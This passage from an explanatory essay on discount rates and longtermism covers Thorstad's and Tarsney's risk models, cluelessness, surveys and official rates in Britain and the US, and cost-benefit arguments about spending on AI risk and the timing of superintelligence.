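A long dangerous period removes nearly all the benefit, since humanity would probably not get through it whatever people did this century.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will be brief and then give way to great safety. The astronomer Carl Sagan and, later, Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail how that would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument, an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad answers that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that societies rarely divide their spending in the best way. Settling space would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6.

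These are good reasons not to take a fall in risk for granted. However, Thorstad sets aside in a footnote the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, which is an important part of Shulman's case. If there are two dangerous centuries and the risk then falls to Shulman's one in a million per century, Thorstad's formula makes the same 10% cut worth about 16,000 centuries. Even a 1% chance of this scenario would contribute 160 centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes this objection, arguing that his conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that the risk ever falls close to zero.

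Thorstad points out that if the risk of extinction is high and lasting, critics who want the far future to weigh less can get much of what they want without claiming that anyone's life counts for less because it comes later.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a related conclusion by asking which kinds of death should make people impatient. A selfish person has the same reason to discount for their own death as for everyone's. For someone who cares about a whole family line or society, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If the population is constant and there is no pure time preference, the discount rate equals the extinction risk.

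A higher risk of extinction therefore reduces the value of any project whose benefits come late, including projects to prevent extinction. If a safeguard takes a century to build, the chance that anyone will be left to use it is about 90% at a yearly risk of 0.1%, but only 37% at 1%. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk itself, since these also lower the discount rate. This exception covers most of what longtermists want to fund. Part of the paradox still remains, because permanently halving a yearly risk of 1% adds 100 years to the expected future, while permanently halving a risk of 0.1% adds 1,000.

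The paradox is less convincing when Growiec and Prettner also use it to explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. They themselves observe that politicians act as though the risk of extinction were about zero, and a risk that people ignore cannot be what makes them impatient.

### How fast influence fades

Extinction is only one way an act's effects can end. A reform may lapse, or someone else might have introduced it a century later anyway. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might eventually take its place. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* combines such events into a single yearly rate, r, at which the difference an act has made ends.

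Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemic risks would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. He deliberately uses a low figure for that increase. He supposes that all human labour over those thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and calculates that the share of that labour $1 million can buy would raise it by 2 in 100 trillion.

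If humanity stays on Earth, Tarsney values each year of its survival at 6 billion years of healthy life. Multiplying that by 2 in 100 trillion gives 0.00012 of a healthy year. The difference would have to last about 83 million years to match the health programmes, so r must be below about 0.000000012 a year. If humanity spreads to other stars, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the research does more good than the health programmes whenever r is below about 0.000135, or 1 in 7,400. Any constant rate of fading eventually overtakes this growth, but at the threshold rate this takes about 22,000 years.

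The forum author's long-run risk of 1 in 10,000 falls between these thresholds. At that value of r, the research would do about three times as much good as the health programmes if people settle space, and about an eight-thousandth as much if they don't. Someone could therefore accept the essay's pessimism about risk and still be a longtermist if they expected people to settle the stars.

Tarsney's threshold also depends on his other assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and Earth eventually supported a hundred times as much well-being as it does now, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to 0.6% a year. When he accounts for uncertainty about the rate and about space settlement, the case for the research becomes much stronger, for the same reason that a chance of safety dominates Shulman's average. But much of the research's expected value may then come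 from tiny probabilities of enormous populations. Many people are unwilling to let such probabilities decide what they do, and Tarsney does not claim to have shown that they should. Shulman's better-than-even odds of lasting safety partly ease this worry, though the chance that any one grant will decide the outcome is still minute.

### When nobody can tell good effects from bad

The models so far assume that an act does good for as long as its effects last. Cluelessness is doubt about that assumption. The best-known example comes from James Lenman's 2000 paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, in which a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems plainly good, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Most acts that affect other people eventually change who meets whom and therefore who is born, and the results can matter far more than anything the agent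 intended.

Greaves argued in 2016, in *Cluelessness*, that cases like this one are less troubling than they look. Killing the woman might also have led to a tyrant, and the bandit knew nothing that made one disaster more likely than the other. He could treat these possibilities as cancelling out and decide based on the effects he could foresee. Cases are harder when there is real evidence on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh it. Preventing deaths from malaria, for instance, may change the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this would help later generations and that it would harm them.

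Mogensen developed the problem further in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). If the evidence does not single out one set of probabilities, a reasonable person may have to consider many sets, and can call one act better than another only if it is better under every set. By that standard, he argues, people who care about all the effects of their donations may be unable to say that the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

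Suppose a clueless planner discounts a programme's distant effects anyway. The programme saves ten lives now, and its distant effects could be anything from a million lives saved to a million lost. Dividing the distant effects by 1,000 leaves a range from 1,000 saved to 1,000 lost, so the planner still can't tell whether the programme does good overall. A much heavier discount would shrink the range to fewer than ten lives either way and give the planner an answer. But it would also dismiss distant effects that people can foresee, such as a leak from badly buried waste.

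Tarsney's model does not solve the problem either, because he assumes precise probabilities and assumes that a grant makes survival more likely. Longtermists usually reply that some acts have distant effects whose direction is clear, and that preventing extinction is the best example. This reply supports the goal of preventing extinction better than it supports particular ways of pursuing it. The technology for pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Thorstad reports that Ord and others who worry most about extinction think developing it would be a mistake. Preventing extinction is also good only if the future is likely to contain more good than bad, which is another judgement about distant effects.

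Greaves and MacAskill also suggest paying for research, or saving money for people who will know more. This is sensible where knowledge is likely to improve, but there is little evidence about how far ahead people can learn to predict. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts covering more than a century, and the shorter-range studies he cites find that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go. Research can also have harmful effects, and savings can pass to people who misuse them.

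Cluelessness also poses a problem for critics who would prefer to help people alive today. Saving a child from malaria has distant effects too, and if nobody can judge those, nobody can say that saving the child makes the world better on the whole. Critics can answer that people should act on the effects they can foresee and ignore the rest. They would then need to explain why being unable to foresee an effect justifies ignoring it, and a longtermist could accept the same rule and apply it to any distant effect that someone can foresee.

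## The rates that people, markets and governments use, and what they imply for AI risk

Nearly everyone discounts the future in practice. Borrowers pay interest to have things sooner, investors demand a return for waiting, and governments give later benefits less weight. These interest rates and official rates are whole discount rates (r), which include more than pure time preference (δ), and few studies have tried to isolate δ. The rates therefore don't establish that other people have a positive δ, though a critic could reasonably ask why longtermists set theirs at zero.

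### Asking economists and asking the public

For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues contacted 627 economists in 2014 who had published on discounting in leading journals. They asked them to advise an imaginary international body on projects with effects more than a century away. Of the 180 who gave a figure for δ, more chose zero than any other value, and about 38% chose 0.1% or less. The median was 0.5%, and some much higher answers, up to 8%, raised the mean to 1.1%. Many economists therefore agree with longtermists that δ should be zero or close to it, but there is no consensus for zero.

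The same economists agreed more about r than about δ. Their median r was 2%, and over three quarters could accept that figure. They recommended 2.3% on average, whereas applying the Ramsey formula to their own answers would have given an average of 3.5%. Many departed from the formula to allow for uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature, so nobody can infer an economist's δ from their r.

This survey measures opinions about what δ, the rate of pure time preference, ought to be. Publishing on discounting gives an economist no special authority on whether later lives matter less.

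In surveys of about 3,000 American households, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (*Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, 1994) asked respondents to choose between two programmes that cost the same, one saving people now and the other saving people later. The median respondent treated saving six people in 25 years, or about 45 people in 100 years, as equal to saving one today. That implies a discount rate of 7.4% a year over 25 years and just under 4% a year over 100 years.

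These answers may not measure δ directly, even though they concern lives and so should not be affected by the growth term. Many people who chose the present programme explained that society would probably find another way to save the later group. This is a prediction about technology, and someone can believe it while giving every life equal weight.

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, tested how much the wording matters. Questions like those in the earlier surveys again produced high rates. But when he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, most said the two were equally bad. This wording comes closer to measuring δ, because it states that both people die, which rules out a later rescue. It may also encourage people to give the answer that sounds most decent. Together, the two studies show that the public has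 no settled discount rate that longtermists could be contradicting.

### A price for the twenty-second century

Markets rarely price anything a century away, but the British and Singaporean housing markets do. Buyers there can own a home forever (a freehold) or for a fixed term (a leasehold). The price difference between a freehold and a 100-year lease on the same home is what buyers will pay today to own it after the lease ends.

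*Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) compares property sales in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013, adjusting for differences between properties. Leases of about 100 years sold for 10–15% less than freeholds, and leases of 125 to 150 years for 5–8% less. Leases of more than 700 years sold for the same price as freeholds.

If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at r, the share of a freehold's value that comes from rents after year T is e^(−(r−g)T). A gap of 12% at 100 years means that r − g is about 2.1%. Rents have grown by about 0.5% a year after inflation, so r is about 2.6%. If buyers discounted rents at 6.5%, a cautious estimate of the return on housing, the gap would be 1% at most.

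This is the full discount rate on a risky income, and δ can be only part of it. The rate may not reveal any concern for later people either. Someone who buys a freehold at age 60 can pay for the rents of 2120 just because the next buyer will pay for them too. The result still undermines the idea that markets treat the distant future as almost worthless.

### Official rates in Britain and the United States

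The British Treasury has cut its headline discount rate from 3.5%, where it had stood since 2003, to 3%. It announced the cut in September 2026 as part of plans to boost investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). On 28 October it revised the approach to discounting in *The Green Book* (2013), its manual that departments use to judge spending.

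The change followed an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), by Freeman and Groom, two economists who had also worked on the 2018 survey. They arrived at their 3% as follows.

| Part of the rate | Old rate | Reviewers' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth term (ηg) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Allowance for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
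| Rounding, after comparison with other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Risk adjustment | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

Only half a percentage point of either total is pure time preference. At that rate, a million people living 1,500 years from now would together count for about 560 living people, compared with a third of one person at 1%. The research centre CETEx urged the reviewers to set δ at zero. The reviewers kept it at 0.5%, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion, but admitted that good estimates of what society prefers are scarce. Because they relied partly on expert opinion, the British figure doesn't independently confirm what economists say in surveys.

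HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* described the old risk adjustment as covering disruptions such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. The reviewers kept the figure but justified it entirely by the second reason. The adjustment is not the catastrophe rate, and the Treasury did not think that humanity had a 1% chance of dying out each year.

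By the same logic, projects that pay off in bad times should have a lower discount rate. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5% for measures such as pandemic preparedness, falling to 0.75% after 75 years. A benefit worth £100 in a century would then be worth £34 today, compared with about £8 on their schedule for ordinary projects. The argument would also apply to a safeguard against an AI disaster that left survivors poorer, but not to one against extinction, because it depends on there being survivors who are poorer.

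The old rules also treated lives differently from money, discounting health at only 1.5% by leaving out the growth term. For very long projects, officials had to repeat the calculation with δ at zero. The reviewers would replace this second calculation with a list of undiscounted benefits by date, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. They would use no standard rate beyond 125 years.

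In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets the discount rates for judging regulations. Its 2023 guidance used 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximates what savers earn on government debt and the 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on private capital, so neither has a separate component for δ. For effects on later generations, the 2003 guidance allows agencies to use rates from 1% to 7%. At those rates, a benefit in 100 years is worth between 37% and 0.1% of the same benefit today.

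### Stern, Nordhaus and what behaviour can settle

Economists have already disagreed about whether figures like these can be used to settle a moral question. In a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern argued that impartiality required a δ close to zero. He set δ at 0.1% a year, only to account for the risk of extinction, and his central overall discount rate was 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus preferred a long-term rate of 4.5%, based on the returns that people actually earn, and accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Stern's rate would justify spending about $249,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage a century from now, while Nordhaus's would justify spending about $12,000.

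*A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (Mintz-Woo 2021) calls the two approaches descriptivism and prescriptivism. Descriptivists base each part of the discount rate on people's observed or stated preferences, while prescriptivists also draw on moral considerations.

Nordhaus reasonably pointed out that if ordinary investments return 4.5%, a climate project that returns 1.4% could leave later people worse off than investing the same sum for them would. This argument holds even if δ is zero, but it works only if somebody keeps the money invested for a century and then hands it over. As Parfit argued, it also does not cover losses such as deaths.

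Market returns are much weaker evidence about δ. With growth of 1.5%, a return of 4.5% fits a δ of zero and an η of 3, a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, or a δ of 3% and an η of 1, and observing r cannot show which combination is right. The 4.5% is itself doubtful over long periods, since the housing data suggest much lower rates for income a century away. Market rates also reflect the choices of savers who are mostly providing for themselves and their families, and future people cannot take part in the market.

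Even a perfect measurement of the public's δ would only show how much people care about those who come later. Stern and Nordhaus disagree about whether people care enough, and so do longtermists and their critics.

### How much depends on a rate of exactly zero

Suppose the population stays at 8 billion, every year is as good as the present one, and humanity would otherwise survive forever. The whole future is then worth 1/δ years of present welfare, by the same sum that gave 1/h years for a constant catastrophe rate h. The last column of the table gives the value of cutting the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point.

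| Pure time preference (δ) | Value of the whole future, in years of present welfare | Value of the cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 billion life-years |
| 0.5% | 200 | 16 billion life-years |
| 1% | 100 | 8 billion life-years |
| 3% | 33 | 2.7 billion life-years |

These figures also assume that it is a loss when possible people never exist. Someone who rejects that assumption and counts only people alive now, with 40 undiscounted years left for each, would value the same cut at 3.2 billion life-years. That is two fifths of the figure at 1%, and more than the figure at 3%.

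A critic who discounts future lives at a rate (δ) of 1% a year, or ignores future generations altogether, must still regard a percentage point of extinction risk as enormously important. Counting only people alive today, the expected loss equals the remaining lives of 80 million people.

A zero rate matters far more when the chance of success is tiny. Spending $1 billion on public health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10 million years of healthy life, by Tarsney's estimate. To match that, a $1 billion safety project would have to cut extinction risk by 1 in 32,000 if only living people count, or by 1 in 80,000 if everyone counts at a δ of 1%. A cut of 1 in 800 million would be enough if there is no discount and we expect 100 trillion future people, as Greaves and her colleagues suggest, each living 80 years. Nobody can tell whether a project has changed the risk by so little,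 and the dispute over δ has the greatest effect on how people spend money when the changes are this small.

### Judging AI risk by ordinary standards

Several published calculations reach strong conclusions about catastrophic risk without giving the far future equal weight. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones's model generally supports spending at least 1% of national output a year on AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. The result depends heavily on whether the spending would work, which is much harder to estimate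 than the value of a life.

Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the US government's cost-benefit methods to measures against several dangers, including AI. The measures they propose would cost less than $400 billion and, in their judgement, cut the risk of an existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that would save an expected 330,000 American lives at about $1.2 million each, while federal agencies routinely spend up to about $10 million to save one. Even if every death came at the end of the decade and the government discounted at 7%, the cost per life would only double.

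The reduction in risk is again the uncertain figure. If the measures achieved a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley expect, the programme would cost about $12 million per life saved and be borderline value for money. But the calculation leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born, so accepting Lloyd's special duty to nearer people gives no reason to reject it. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to argue for government action on these ordinary cost-benefit grounds.

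In other decisions, the weight given to the future does change the answer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether speeding up science is good if it also brings forward the ability to engineer deadly viruses, which AI may make easier. His preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science has historically done about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. New dangers that don't end civilisation would have to kill more than about 0.15% of people a year to outweigh such benefits, and he finds that the best forecasts are well below that.

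The risk of extinction makes it less clear whether faster science is beneficial. Clancy relies on a tournament in which about 170 people, half specialists and half generalists with good forecasting records, debated long-run risks. If the specialists are right, faster science does more harm than good in one version of his model when the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With a constant population, that threshold corresponds to a δ of 1%, so faster science would be harmful at the British government's 0.5% but beneficial at 3%.

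The forecasters disagreed about extinction risk even more than the economists disagreed about δ. The generalists' figures imply a yearly risk 140 times lower than the specialists' do. If the threshold rises in proportion, the future would have to be worth about 14,000 years of present welfare, which requires a δ below 0.007%. Clancy leans towards the generalists.

### Choices that the rate cannot change, and choices that it can

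In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord identifies a class of decisions that do not depend on δ. He imagines a technology that would make all future life k times as good if humanity survives its development, which happens with probability s. Let V be the value of the future without it, discounted in any way that gives a finite total. Developing the technology is worth s × k × V, and never developing it is worth V. The two are equal when s = 1/k, whatever the discount rate. Population growth and later extinction risk also cancel out, as long as the choice does not affect them.

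Ord was generalising a result from an earlier paper by Jones, *The AI Dilemma*. It implies that if advanced AI would make life ten times as good, a 90% chance of extinction would be acceptable to someone with a δ of 3% as much as to a longtermist. Ord replies that humanity has options besides taking the risk now or giving up the technology forever. Most people worried about AI want to develop it more slowly and carefully, and he concedes that the value of delay depends on the discount rate.

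Whether it is worth delaying a risky technology depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose that developing the technology today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that waiting ten years would make it safer. With no pure time preference, any lasting reduction in the risk justifies the wait. At a rate of 0.1%, the risk must fall to about 9.2%, and at 1% to about 1.6%. At 3%, the delay is not worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk, because the loss of ten years of benefits outweighs the gain in safety.

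Counting only people now alive can also support building superintelligence quickly, even with no discount on their welfare. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to make extinction a longtermist priority, takes this approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since ageing will kill nearly everyone now alive. In his simplest case, people have about 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it ends ageing and they survive its arrival. Building it then lengthens the average life unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 97%. In his fuller models, safety improves with time, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before deploying it.

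The argument assumes that superintelligence would extend lives enormously and soon, and it gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. Longtermists who count those generations would accept a much longer delay for a modest gain in safety. A positive discount rate also weakens Bostrom's simplest case, because most of the extra years come centuries from now. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 present years and 40 years about 23, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 30%.
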